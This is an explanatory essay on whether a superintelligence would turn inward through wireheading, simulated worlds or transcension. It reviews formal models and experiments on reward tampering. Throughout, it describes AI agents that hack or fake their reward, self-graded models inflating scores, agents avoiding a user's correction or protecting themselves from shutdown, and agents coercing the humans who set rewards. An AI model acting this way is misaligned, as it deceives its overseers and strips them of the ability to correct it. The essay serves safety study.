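# Would a superintelligence turn inward? Wireheading, simulated worlds and the transcension hypothesis

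## What turning inward means, and what evidence there is

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. People who worry about such a system usually picture it acting on the outside world by gathering energy and materials, building things, and pushing aside people who are in the way. Others think a very capable system would stop bothering with the outside world and turn inward, to its own reward, to simulated worlds, or to computation for its own sake. This raises the questions of whether a superintelligence would turn inward and, if it did, whether it would then leave people alone.

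It is easy to confuse the two, as the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach did, half in jest, in a tweet reproduced in the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*. His "theorem" holds that no superintelligent AI will take on a task harder than hacking its own reward function. *The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay that gives the idea a charitable reading, argues that an AI clever enough to kill everyone to make more paperclips could more easily bribe somebody to change its source code, or fire gamma rays into its own memory until its counter reads the maximum. On this view, a harmless inward turn is the most likely way for a superintelligence to go wrong.

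*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a paper in AI Magazine, starts from nearly the same premise and argues that an advanced agent may come to treat the reward signal itself as the goal and take over its supply. But the researchers conclude in The Decoder that such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. A superintelligence that turned inward could therefore still be dangerous to people.

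The two conclusions differ because getting a maximal reward is not the same as keeping it. A system that has set its reward to the maximum still runs on hardware that needs power, and people can cut the power. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) conjectures in passing that a stable version of this state could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. Even as a conjecture, this is enough to show that "easier than making paperclips" describes reaching the maximum and is little guide to how hard it would be to stay there for years.

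### Three forms of the inward turn

In the simplest form of turning inward, a system sets its own reward to the maximum. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, produced a small case of this by training language models to answer questions and grade their own answers, with the grade as the reward. On news summarisation, one model's reward climbed to about 0.95 out of 1, while the quality of its summaries, measured against reference texts, stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward instead, reward and quality were both about 0.20. The model was not superintelligent, and it turned inward only in the sense that it gave its own work high grades.

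In the second form, the system lives in a simulated world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) counts virtual-reality headsets as a real instance, since people build them partly to convince their own brains that they are somewhere more interesting. The paper also describes a toy agent on a grid that earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area and can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. Its best plan is to cover the whole view with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area, so it still has to reach a real location. The extreme case is the delusion box, a formal device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them.

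The third form is dense computation for its own sake, and the standard example is a civilisation rather than a single machine. According to John Smart's transcension hypothesis, advanced civilisations move into ever denser and smaller computation, ending in black-hole-like conditions, instead of spreading through space. Such a civilisation isn't faking a reward and may be getting exactly what it wants, so arguments about faked rewards do little to support or undermine the hypothesis.

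### Agents, rewards and training

Most of the theory describes an agent, which is anything that chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image. In reinforcement learning, the environment also sends a reward, a number that is supposed to measure how well the agent is doing.

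Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give a compact formal version. Call the full record of actions and observations up to step $k$ the history $h_k$. A utility function $u$ assigns each history a value between 0 and 1. A horizon function $w(t,k)$ says how much a future step $k$ counts when the agent decides at step $t$. In the simplest case $w$ is 1 for the next $m$ steps and 0 after that. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected value of

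$$\sum_{k \ge t} w(t,k)\, u(h_k).$$

For a reinforcement-learning agent, $u(h_k)$ is the reward received at step $k$. The formula contains no term for clean floors or real diamonds. Everitt and colleagues therefore separate the intended reward, which tracks the task, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The agent maximises the observed reward, and its designers hope that this continues to match the intended one.

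Africa and Ting prove that if manipulating the measurement always yields the maximum reward and honest work yields less, the best policy is always to manipulate. Let the maximum reward be 1, and let honest work yield at most $r$, with $r$ below 1. Let $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, be the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before (a gradual kind of horizon). Manipulating forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Working honestly once and then acting optimally is worth at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r$, which is positive for every $\gamma$, so working honestly at any step lowers the total.

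The proof assumes that the manipulating action is available in every state, so nobody can take it away. That simplification is reasonable for the first question, but it excludes the second. If people could remove the action, the agent would value keeping it, and the proof doesn't address what the agent would do to keep it.

How far ahead an agent plans also affects whether it wireheads. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised agents, includes a grid with one special tile. Once an agent steps on it, its reward is always about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number the program can safely handle. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, ran agents in this grid and in variants of it. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity to wirehead, but they took it consistently once the researchers let them plan far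 enough ahead.

Real AI systems do not work by evaluating that formula. A language model is a very large set of numerical parameters, and reinforcement learning adjusts them. Each time the model produced an answer in Africa and Ting's training runs, a program computed the reward and subtracted a running average of earlier rewards. The program then changed the parameters to make similar answers more likely if the result was positive and less likely if it was negative. The reward was used to change the model rather than given to it.

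This leaves open what the finished system aims at. Training might produce a reward-seeker, which aims at reward itself, but it might also produce a system that aims at the task, or one with a set of habits that happened to score well. The proofs about reward-maximising agents apply directly only to the reward-seeker. Even then, much depends on whether its aim ends with the current episode (the stretch of actions that share one reward in training) or extends beyond it, because a system that aims only at reward within the episode has less reason to secure its future.

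### A cleaning robot with four options

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates many of these problems with an office cleaning robot. Suppose the robot earns more reward the less dirt its camera shows, and an onboard program turns the camera's picture into a score and stores it in memory. The robot can raise its score by cleaning the floor, sweeping the dirt under a rug, putting a cloth over its camera, or writing the top score into its own memory.

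All four options can produce the same score, but only the first does the job. The other three are reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They differ in where the robot intervenes. With the rug, it changes the office but not its own equipment. With the cloth, it takes control of its observations, and the program correctly computes a score from a false picture. With the memory edit, the score no longer depends on the office or the picture.

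The last two options interfere with the reward channel, which is everything between events in the world and the reward number: sensors, graders, code, memory, and the people who set the number. Majha and colleagues identify six points of attack on the machine side of this channel: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the process that produces observations, the agent's stored beliefs, and the procedure that updates those beliefs. Which of these attacks would raise the reward depends on how the reward is computed. If the robot's score came from dirt sensors in the floor, putting a cloth over the camera would not raise it.

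People belong on the list because they often set the reward. If an office manager types in the robot's score each evening, the manager is part of the channel. Amodei and colleagues find this case particularly concerning because it gives the agent an incentive to coerce or harm the person to get reward. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) likewise treats control over feedback as a motive for conflict, distinct from wanting more physical resources.

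Wireheading, in the wide sense, is reward hacking in which the agent takes control of its reward channel, but authors draw the line in different places. Majha and colleagues count the cloth over the camera as wireheading. Amodei and colleagues class a robot that closes its eyes as a case of imperfect perception, and keep "wireheading" for tampering with whatever physically computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues call the cloth tampering with the reward function's input, which they distinguish from tampering with the function. The online post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses a still narrower definition, which covers only direct tampering with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, such as setting the register that holds the reward.

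Researchers also disagree about how the larger categories fit together. Africa and Ting make wireheading a subset of reward hacking. Majha and colleagues treat it as a separate category alongside "specification gaming", the exploitation of flaws in the reward's design, and conjecture that the two cover every way in which an agent's goals can conflict with its designer's. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) groups "reward hacking" with "specification gaming", and "wireheading" with "reward tampering". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking by whether it exploits flawed scoring rules or loopholes in the environment, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. The boundary between the rug and the cloth is fuzzy too, because both put fabric between the dirt and the lens. The wide sense is more useful for the two questions here, because an agent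 that depends on a camera, a program and a manager may have reason to control all of them.

The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in a 1969 novella, later titled *Death by Ecstasy*, in which a man is found starved to death with a device plugged into the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven had in mind experiments from the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Computer people used the word differently for a while. The hacker-slang dictionary entry *wirehead* defines it as a hardware hacker or network expert, and traces it to the slang for a brain-stimulation addict. AI researchers adopted the older meaning. AISafety.info's *what is wireheading* explains it as something reaching into an agent's head and turning up a counter that shows how satisfied the agent is.

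### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect, and each kind has its own limits. Formal models show what the best policy would be under stated assumptions, and Ring and Orseau do not even require their agents to be computable. Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of what an agent can influence, and caution that the diagrams can rule out an incentive to tamper but cannot prove that one exists.

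Experiments show what a particular learning system ends up doing, which may differ from what an ideal agent would do. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key and get through a locked door, with a small extra reward for relieving simulated needs. Some agents also had a button that reset those needs at once. He calculated that, on every layout he sampled, an agent does best by solving the task and pressing the button once or twice along the way. The trained agents solved it in 2 of 80 runs with the button and in 71 of 80 without it, and those with the button kept acting almost at random. We could not have predicted this result from a proof about an ideal agent, and it is little evidence of how an agent that plans well would behave.

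| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models of idealised agents | Which goals and reward channels make an inward turn the best policy, and whether defending it pays | Whether training produces such agents |
| Brain stimulation in animals and people | What evolved brains do when reward comes directly and cheaply | What a machine with another design and far better foresight would do |
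| Experiments on learning systems | Whether a given algorithm finds and uses a way to reward itself | Whether a much more capable system would do the same, or defend the result |
| Conduct of frontier models | How far the pursuit of a score goes in systems that can act on real computers | Whether a model aims at reward itself, since other aims can produce the same acts |
| Physics | How dense and efficient computation can get, and what energy and cooling it needs | Whether any system would choose it |
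| Astronomy | Limits on how many civilisations spread widely or give off large amounts of waste heat | Why the sky looks empty: inward turn, extinction, or nobody there |

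## Formal models: agents that can rewrite their own observations

Ring and Orseau asked what an ideally capable agent would do if it controlled its own inputs. They modeled their agent on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of a general-purpose agent, introduced in 2000.

AIXI starts without knowing what kind of world it is in. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing its observations. A program $n$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-n}$, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI discards any program whose output conflicts with what it has observed. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the programs that remain.

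*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but adds that it is closer to a definition than to an algorithm. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for showing what a learner with unlimited computation would do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes it as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent learning from reward.

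### The agent and the box

Write $h$ for the history so far, $ha$ for that history followed by an action $a$, and $hao$ for the same thing followed by an observation $o$. From its prior beliefs and the history, the agent works out a probability $\rho(o \mid ha)$ for each possible next observation. Ring and Orseau then define the value of an action and the value of a history in terms of each other:

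$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\, u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probability. The value of a history $h$ of length $|h|$ is its own utility $u(h)$, scaled by the horizon function $w$, plus the value of the best action available next. Applying the two equations alternately amounts to searching a tree of every possible future, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Ring and Orseau study four agents, which all use these equations and differ only in $u$ and $w$.

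The delusion box sits between the agent and an inner environment, which is the world in the ordinary sense. The inner environment produces a true observation $o^e_t$, the box applies a function $d$ to it, and the agent receives only the result, $o_t = d(o^e_t)$. The agent writes $d$ itself. Each of its actions consists of a program $d_t$ for the box to run and an ordinary action $a^e_t$ that goes to the inner environment. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The office cleaning robot would have such a box if it could install any filter it liked behind its own camera while driving around.

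Ring and Orseau use the box to represent any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward. For simplicity, they assume that nothing in the inner environment can inspect or change the program in the box.

### The reinforcement-learning agent

The reinforcement-learning agent's reward is part of its observation, so it passes through the box. The agent can have the box overwrite the reward with a 1, the maximum, at every step. Ring and Orseau claim in their Statement 1 that it will do so, and this follows almost immediately if the agent is certain the box exists.

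An agent that is unsure faces a gamble. Let $P(DB)$ be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Counting reward per step, trying to use the box is worth at least $P(DB)$, because at worst the agent gets 1 if the box exists and nothing if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most

$$P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB)),$$

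because at best a world without a box pays the maximum reward. This upper limit equals $1 - P(DB)(1-\bar r)$. The agent will therefore use the box once $P(DB)$ exceeds $1 - P(DB)(1-\bar r)$, which rearranges to

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that earns more from honest work has less to gain from the box, so it needs to be surer that the box is real.

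These figures are upper bounds because the comparison favors honest work over the box. If honest work instead earns $\bar r$ whether or not there is a box, the agent switches once $P(DB)$ exceeds $\bar r$, which is 0.5 and 0.9 in the two examples. If the ordinary half of the action still earns its usual reward when there is no box, the agent loses nothing by trying, and any probability above zero is enough for it to switch.

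Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a human drug user, except that the agent can still reason and take in information. It only has to falsify one number and can leave its other observations unchanged.

In this part of the model, the agent cannot die and the box cannot fail, so once the agent knows the box is there, every ordinary action leads to the same total reward. Ring and Orseau break ties by dictionary order, so while its reward stayed at 1, the agent would take whichever action came first in its list, harmless or not. The tie disappears in the second half of their paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code and the agent has something to lose.

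### The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 at the moment it achieves its goal, which can happen only once, and 0 at every other time. Its horizon function is $w(t,k) = 2^{t-k}$, so each step of delay halves the value of success. The agent judges success from its observations alone. If the goal is a finished bridge, observations that show a finished bridge count as success, and the box can produce them.

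Let $n$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let $l$ be the number of steps it takes to reach the goal honestly. Using the box is worth at least $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-n}$. Honest work is worth at most $2^{-l}$, with or without a box in the world. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

$$P(DB) > 2^{\,n-l}.$$

If two observations are enough to fake the bridge, the threshold is 1/2 when building it takes 3 steps, 1/8 when it takes 5, and about 1/1,000 when it takes 12. If building is as quick as faking, the threshold is 1 and the argument gives the agent no reason to use the box.

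The longer the honest job takes, the less evidence the agent needs before it tries the shortcut, which is the closest the model comes to Bach's "theorem". But much of the effect comes from the choice of horizon. If each step of delay reduced the value by only 1% instead of half, ten extra steps of building would put the threshold at $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90, and the agent would need to be nearly certain of the box.

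The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight of hypotheses, so the agent makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes before it settles on the true program $q$, where $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior weight. If the true world has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the agent makes about 100 mistakes before identifying it. All the worlds that contain a delusion box have more combined weight than the true world alone. If their combined weight were $2^{-10}$, the agent would be convinced that it had some kind of box after about 10 mistakes, long before it understood the world behind the box. It could then set the box to show a blank screen forever and predict every observation correctly.

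Unlike the reinforcement-learning agent, both of these agents have to replace what they see, so they cannot observe the world while they use the box. Ring and Orseau think this makes them more like people.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

The fourth agent tries to learn as much as it can. Its utility is $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of all the programs that still fit the history. The agent can raise this utility only by observing things that rule programs out. The horizon function counts only the utility $m$ steps ahead, so the agent aims to know as much as possible at that time, regardless of how quickly it learns before then.

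If the agent uses the box to replace the world's output with its own string, every world that contains a box would show it the same string, so the string cannot help it tell those worlds apart. However long it does this, the remaining weight cannot fall below the combined weight of all worlds with a box, say 1/8. If it observes the inner environment instead, the remaining weight can fall towards that of the one true world, say one in a million. An agent that minimises the remaining weight will therefore observe the inner environment rather than use the box this way.

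Orseau gave the intuition more simply in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He said that an agent can easily fake a reward but cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would be putting there. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property, but he was not certain.

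In the same interview he pointed out that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. Given a source of random noise, such as a detuned television, it may treat each unpredictable change as information and watch forever. Orseau accepted that this could well count as self-delusion. The flaw also limits the argument about the box, which depends on the agent being able to predict what its own program will show it. If the box could produce random output, the agent could use it to fill its observations with noise.

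Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired this by changing the utility function. Let $b_t$ be the agent's beliefs after step $t$, meaning the probability it gives to each possible world. Let $\mathrm{Ent}(b_t)$ be the entropy of those beliefs, a measure of how uncertain they are. The repaired agent's utility is the drop in its own uncertainty,

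$$\mathrm{Ent}(b_{t-1}) - \mathrm{Ent}(b_t).$$

If every world the agent considers possible contains the same fair coin, watching the coin land doesn't change the agent's beliefs and gives it no reward.

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) built small working approximations of these agents and ran them in grid mazes. In one test, a single tile gave a reward at random, three times in four. Agents with the older kind of utility function found the tile and stayed on it because its random rewards were then the only unpredictable thing left in the maze, not because their utility depended on reward. Their behavior would have been hard to distinguish from that of reward-seeking agents. In a maze whose layout it also had to learn, the repaired agent found the reward tile early, moved on, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

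### Why an agent that stays interested in the world may still be dangerous

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for an artificial general intelligence because it behaves as its designers intended and doesn't cheat. That doesn't make it safe for people, who figure in its utility function only as a complicated, hard-to-predict part of the environment it is trying to learn about. The function $-\rho(h)$ doesn't distinguish between studying a city by watching it and studying it by taking it apart. The agent would choose whichever ruled out more hypotheses by the step at which its utility is counted.

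People would also have a hard time steering it. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau describes the agent's complete autonomy as an advantage because it needs no teacher. But a teacher's rewards are one way people can get a reinforcement-learning agent to stop doing something. Rewards would have no effect on an agent that values only information, as with the repaired agent that left the reward tile behind.

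A knowledge-seeking agent could run more experiments if it had more equipment and more places to go. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that AIXI-style planning already includes a drive to reduce uncertainty, and that this drive naturally leads an agent to seek broad control over its options, which often looks like power-seeking. The paper is entirely theoretical, so it gives a reason for concern but doesn't show how real systems behave. Still, it suggests that curiosity is a poor guarantee of good behaviour. The agent also has a reason to protect itself, since it can't learn anything more once it is switched off.

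So whether an agent uses the box doesn't determine whether it is safe for people. One agent in the model never uses it but might experiment on people. Another uses it at once, and how it treats people depends on how it chooses between actions it values equally.

### How far the arguments carry

Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument about the reinforcement-learning agent and agrees that the arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. He also notes that they work for any prior beliefs, so they don't depend on how AIXI weights programs. They hold even if the agent keeps only the most probable model of its world. This weakens the objection that no real machine reasons like AIXI, at least as far as beliefs are concerned.

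The box isn't essential either. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, got the same behaviour from a chess-playing agent that has no box and simply acts on the world once. A referee looks at the board and issues a true reward, but the agent receives whatever its sensor reports. The agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r,$$

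where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$ and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of receiving reward $r$ in that state. The referee's verdict doesn't appear in the sum. If the agent predicts that a sensor it has tampered with will report a win more reliably than good chess would, it tampers with the sensor.

The claim that the knowledge-seeker will refuse the box has weaker support. Statement 4 covers only an optimal version of the agent that already knows the true program of its world. This version can still seek knowledge because Ring and Orseau use the true program only to forecast what it will observe, and they score it by the beliefs of a learner who doesn't know the program. They expect the learning version to behave similarly but don't show that it does. Even for the optimal version, they claim only that it will not use the box consistently, so it might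 still do so occasionally.

A more serious gap is how an agent finds out about the box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough for $P(DB)$ to be as high as the argument requires, but AIXI may not explore that much. Aslanides and colleagues explain that it doesn't explore enough to guarantee that it ends up acting optimally. Their approximations of it effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps, and in one maze the agent settled for a poor reward tile without ever finding a better one. Given the threshold of 0.91 for an agent that earns 0.9 honestly, an agent that explores this little and does well enough at its job might never look for the box. I wouldn't rely on this for reassurance about a superintelligence, though.

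The simulated agents looked only six steps ahead. A far more capable system would probably know, from reading about sensors and computers, that it could tamper with its own.

The agents in the model are also outside the world they act on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. The delusion box lets the player tamper with the screen, but nothing in the game can affect the player. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world, so its own actions and those of people can damage the part that makes its decisions.

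Ring and Orseau argue that incomputable agents are useful for discussing the limits of computable ones, because only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the best strategy. But this choice means the results describe explicit maximisers, so among trained systems the reward thresholds apply directly only to a reward-seeker that plans well.

Even for a perfect planner, the result depends on the utility function. The three agents that use the box can all satisfy their utility functions with observations they create themselves. Hibbard proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead, so that a false picture of a bridge would no longer count as a bridge.

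## Formal models: whether a simulated world would satisfy the agent's goal

Hibbard's proposal relies on the difference between a goal about what the agent perceives and a goal about the outside world. A good enough simulation satisfies a goal about perceptions, but it leaves the outside world unchanged. So whether a capable system would retreat into a simulated world depends heavily on which of these its goal is about.

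In a hypothetical example, one agent's goal is "the camera shows 100 paperclips" and another's is "100 paperclips exist". No paperclips exist yet. Each agent has a machine that makes paperclips and a simulator that can permanently replace the camera's picture with a scene containing 100 paperclips. The machine succeeds with probability 0.9 and the simulator with probability 0.99, independently of each other. Each agent gets a utility of 1 if its goal holds when the day ends and 0 otherwise.

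| Option | "The camera shows 100 paperclips" | "100 paperclips exist" |
|---|---|---|
| Make the paperclips | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Enter the simulation | 0.99 | 0 |
| Make the paperclips, then enter the simulation | 0.999 | 0.90 |

If the agent with the camera goal has to choose between making paperclips and entering the simulation, it enters the simulation. If it can do both without giving anything up, it also makes the paperclips, but only as a backup in case the simulator fails. The agent with the goal about the world gets nothing from the simulation alone, but it is indifferent to entering once it has made the paperclips. A goal about the world therefore doesn't keep an agent out of simulations permanently. If the paperclips had to last, this agent would have a reason to stay outside, because somebody might take them while it was in the simulation.

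The zero in the table assumes that the agent does its scoring before it enters the simulated world. At that point it can foresee that it will see 100 paperclips and may even come to believe they are real. But its goal is about how many paperclips will exist, whatever it later believes, and it expects none.

Everitt and Hutter write this as a change to the formula for their chess-playing agent. What they call a utility agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

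$$\sum_s B(s \mid a)\, u(s),$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is still the probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $u(s)$ is the utility of that state. The received reward has dropped out, so an agent gains nothing by making its sensor report a win. They add that this agent would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers pleasant delusions, while a reinforcement-learning agent would enter it.

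An agent never has direct access to the state of the world, so Hibbard's version has two steps. His agent first uses its history, including its observations, as evidence to find the most probable model of its environment. It then computes utility from what that model contains, such as the number of paperclips. Taping a photograph of paperclips over the camera lens changes what the camera shows, but a good model includes the tape and the photograph, so its count of paperclips stays the same.

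But somebody has to write the utility function in terms of the agent's own internal representation. If that representation is a neural network, nobody may know which part of it stands for paperclips. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose an agent that learns its utility function from rewards but is restricted to actions after which the reward it expects to receive matches the reward it thinks the resulting state deserves. If it jammed its sensor at "win", it would be nearly certain of a winning reward but not of a winning board, so this restriction rules the action out. They compare jamming the sensor to looking in the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. Their proof covers only a single action and a single reward, and they leave open how to give the agent suitable starting beliefs about its utility function.

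### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

A goal about real paperclips stops an agent from settling for simulated ones only as long as the agent keeps that goal. An agent that can edit its own code might replace it with one that is easier to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies this possibility with agents that, at every step, choose both an ordinary action and any utility function to have next.

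Let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function at step $t$, and let $\gamma$ again be the weight of each step relative to the one before. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then, and maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k).$$

A "realistic" agent judges the whole future by its present utility function:

$$\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_t(h_k).$$

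An "ignorant" agent also uses this second formula, but it expects to go on acting as it does now, whatever changes it makes to its own code. The realistic agent expects the changed code to determine its later actions.

The 2016 paper illustrates the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, the agent can type a command that makes its utility function return 1 in every situation. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the highest possible total is 100, and that the original utility function values good play at 60 and careless play at 10. The hedonistic agent compares 100 with 60 and types the command. The realistic agent predicts that after the change it would value every move equally and play carelessly, so it compares 10 with 60 and refuses. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well either way, so it values both options at 60 and its choice depends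 on how it breaks ties.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent both foresees how a change will affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present utility function. They call such agents realistic, and admit that it is nearly true by definition that these agents perform well. They also show that a realistic agent that starts out optimal will make only harmless changes, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents, which don't foresee how a change will affect their behaviour.

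The theorem doesn't guarantee that the realistic agent will play honest chess. If its utility depends on what the chess program reports, it can tamper with the program without changing its utility function. Ruling that out requires a goal about the board itself, which Hibbard's model-based utility is meant to provide. The theorem also assumes an agent that optimises perfectly and knows what each change would do. An agent that settles for nearly optimal choices can accept a long run of slightly harmful changes to itself, and the loss can grow exponentially over time.

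Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had made the informal version of this argument years earlier. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect both their utility functions and the systems that measure their utility. They would be guarding against what he calls counterfeit utility, a high reading on the measure without the thing it was supposed to measure. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can just increase the number, but a false number is of no use if its goal is to win games.

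Omohundro allows three exceptions to the rule that systems preserve their utility functions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function is zero. A system might delete parts it never expects to use to save storage. It might also add a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms its other goals, and show the change to a rival as a deterrent. He considers the first two unlikely in practice. The third is more interesting because the system changes its goal to serve its existing goal, which a realistic agent could also do if others could read its code. The 2016 theorem excludes this case by assuming that changes inside the agent have no direct effect on the world.

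### Judging the future by the present reward function

Reinforcement-learning agents can use the same idea. Everitt and colleagues, in their 2021 work on reward tampering, credit it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for a hypothetical machine that could rewrite any part of its own code. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$, and let $\Theta_t$ be the settings of the reward function installed at that time. A standard agent planning at step $k$ maximises the first of these sums, and an agent with current-reward-function optimisation maximises the second:

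$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The only change is from $\Theta_t$ to $\Theta_k$. The second agent scores every future state with its current reward function, so later installing one that gives higher rewards would not raise its score.

A version of the diamond grid with a user and two switches illustrates this. The switches set whether each rock and each diamond in the goal area earns $+1$ or $-1$. The designers want diamonds, but the switches initially reward rocks and penalise diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both settings. A standard agent sets both switches to $+1$ and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

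An agent that judges by its current reward function behaves differently depending on whether it anticipates changes to that function. If it takes into account that a corrected version of itself would stop gathering rocks, it avoids the user, leaves the switches alone and goes on gathering rocks. Like the realistic agent, it keeps pursuing its current goal even though that goal is mistaken. If it plans as though its current reward function would also guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches. The user then corrects it and it gathers diamonds, as intended. Failing to anticipate how changes to itself would affect its later actions makes this agent easy to correct, though the same failure made the ignorant agent liable to damage itself.

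Neither design gives the agent a reason to make its reward function more generous, but both can still give it a reason to falsify its inputs. An agent can leave its reward function unchanged and cover its lens with pictures of diamonds, and a simulated world would falsify its inputs more thoroughly.

### The Lebowski theorem

Bach takes the opposite view with his "theorem" that no superintelligence will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function. *The Lebowski Theorem* develops this with an AI whose job is to maximise smiles. The AI could convert the solar system into tiny smiling faces, but tampering with the smile counter would be faster and less likely to fail. On this view, a similar shortcut exists for almost any catastrophe people imagine.

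The usual reply is that an advanced AI would understand that a false count isn't a smile. The essay gives defenders of the theorem two answers. First, an AI can understand this without caring. If its designers reward the counter, it may know that it is cheating and not object. Second, the reply makes alignment look both easy and hard. If an AI can stick so firmly to the real meaning of winning at chess, it should be just as able to stick to an instruction not to endanger anyone.

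The first answer seems right to me, and it fits the formal results. An agent whose utility is the number in the counter will change the number, even if it knows what the number was for. But then the theorem applies only to agents with that kind of goal, while Bach states it for every superintelligence. An agent that wants 100 paperclips to exist can't do its task more easily by hacking the counter, because that makes no paperclips.

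The second answer is weaker because it confuses having a goal about the world with having the goal the designers wanted. An AI that wants tiny smiling faces everywhere would gain nothing from a false count of them, but it would still be a disaster. Its designers gave it a goal about the world, but not a good one. A method that stops an AI from hacking its reward but doesn't improve its goal could therefore turn a harmless failure into a dangerous one.

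One commenter under the essay asks whether the theorem, in using the word "harder", assumes that the AI is lazy. The agents in the formal models don't avoid effort for its own sake. They prefer a shortcut when it is more likely to work, pays off sooner or uses up less of something they value. The same commenter points out that many people pursue goals far harder than getting drugs, which is at least a counterexample to the idea that intelligent beings always take the easiest reward.

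Another suggestion in the comments modifies the theorem so that the AI takes the easiest shortcut it doesn't recognise as cheating. For example, a paperclip maximiser might reason that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop making them. For an agent with a goal about the world, this version is more plausible than the original because it doesn't require tampering with sensors or code, only a goal vague enough to allow a convenient reading.

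### Whether training produces an agent that wants reward

Both sides of the argument over Bach's theorem tend to assume that an AI trained with reward has reward, or something close to it, as its goal. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejects this assumption in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argues that in the usual training methods, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that a system trained this way need not value reward.

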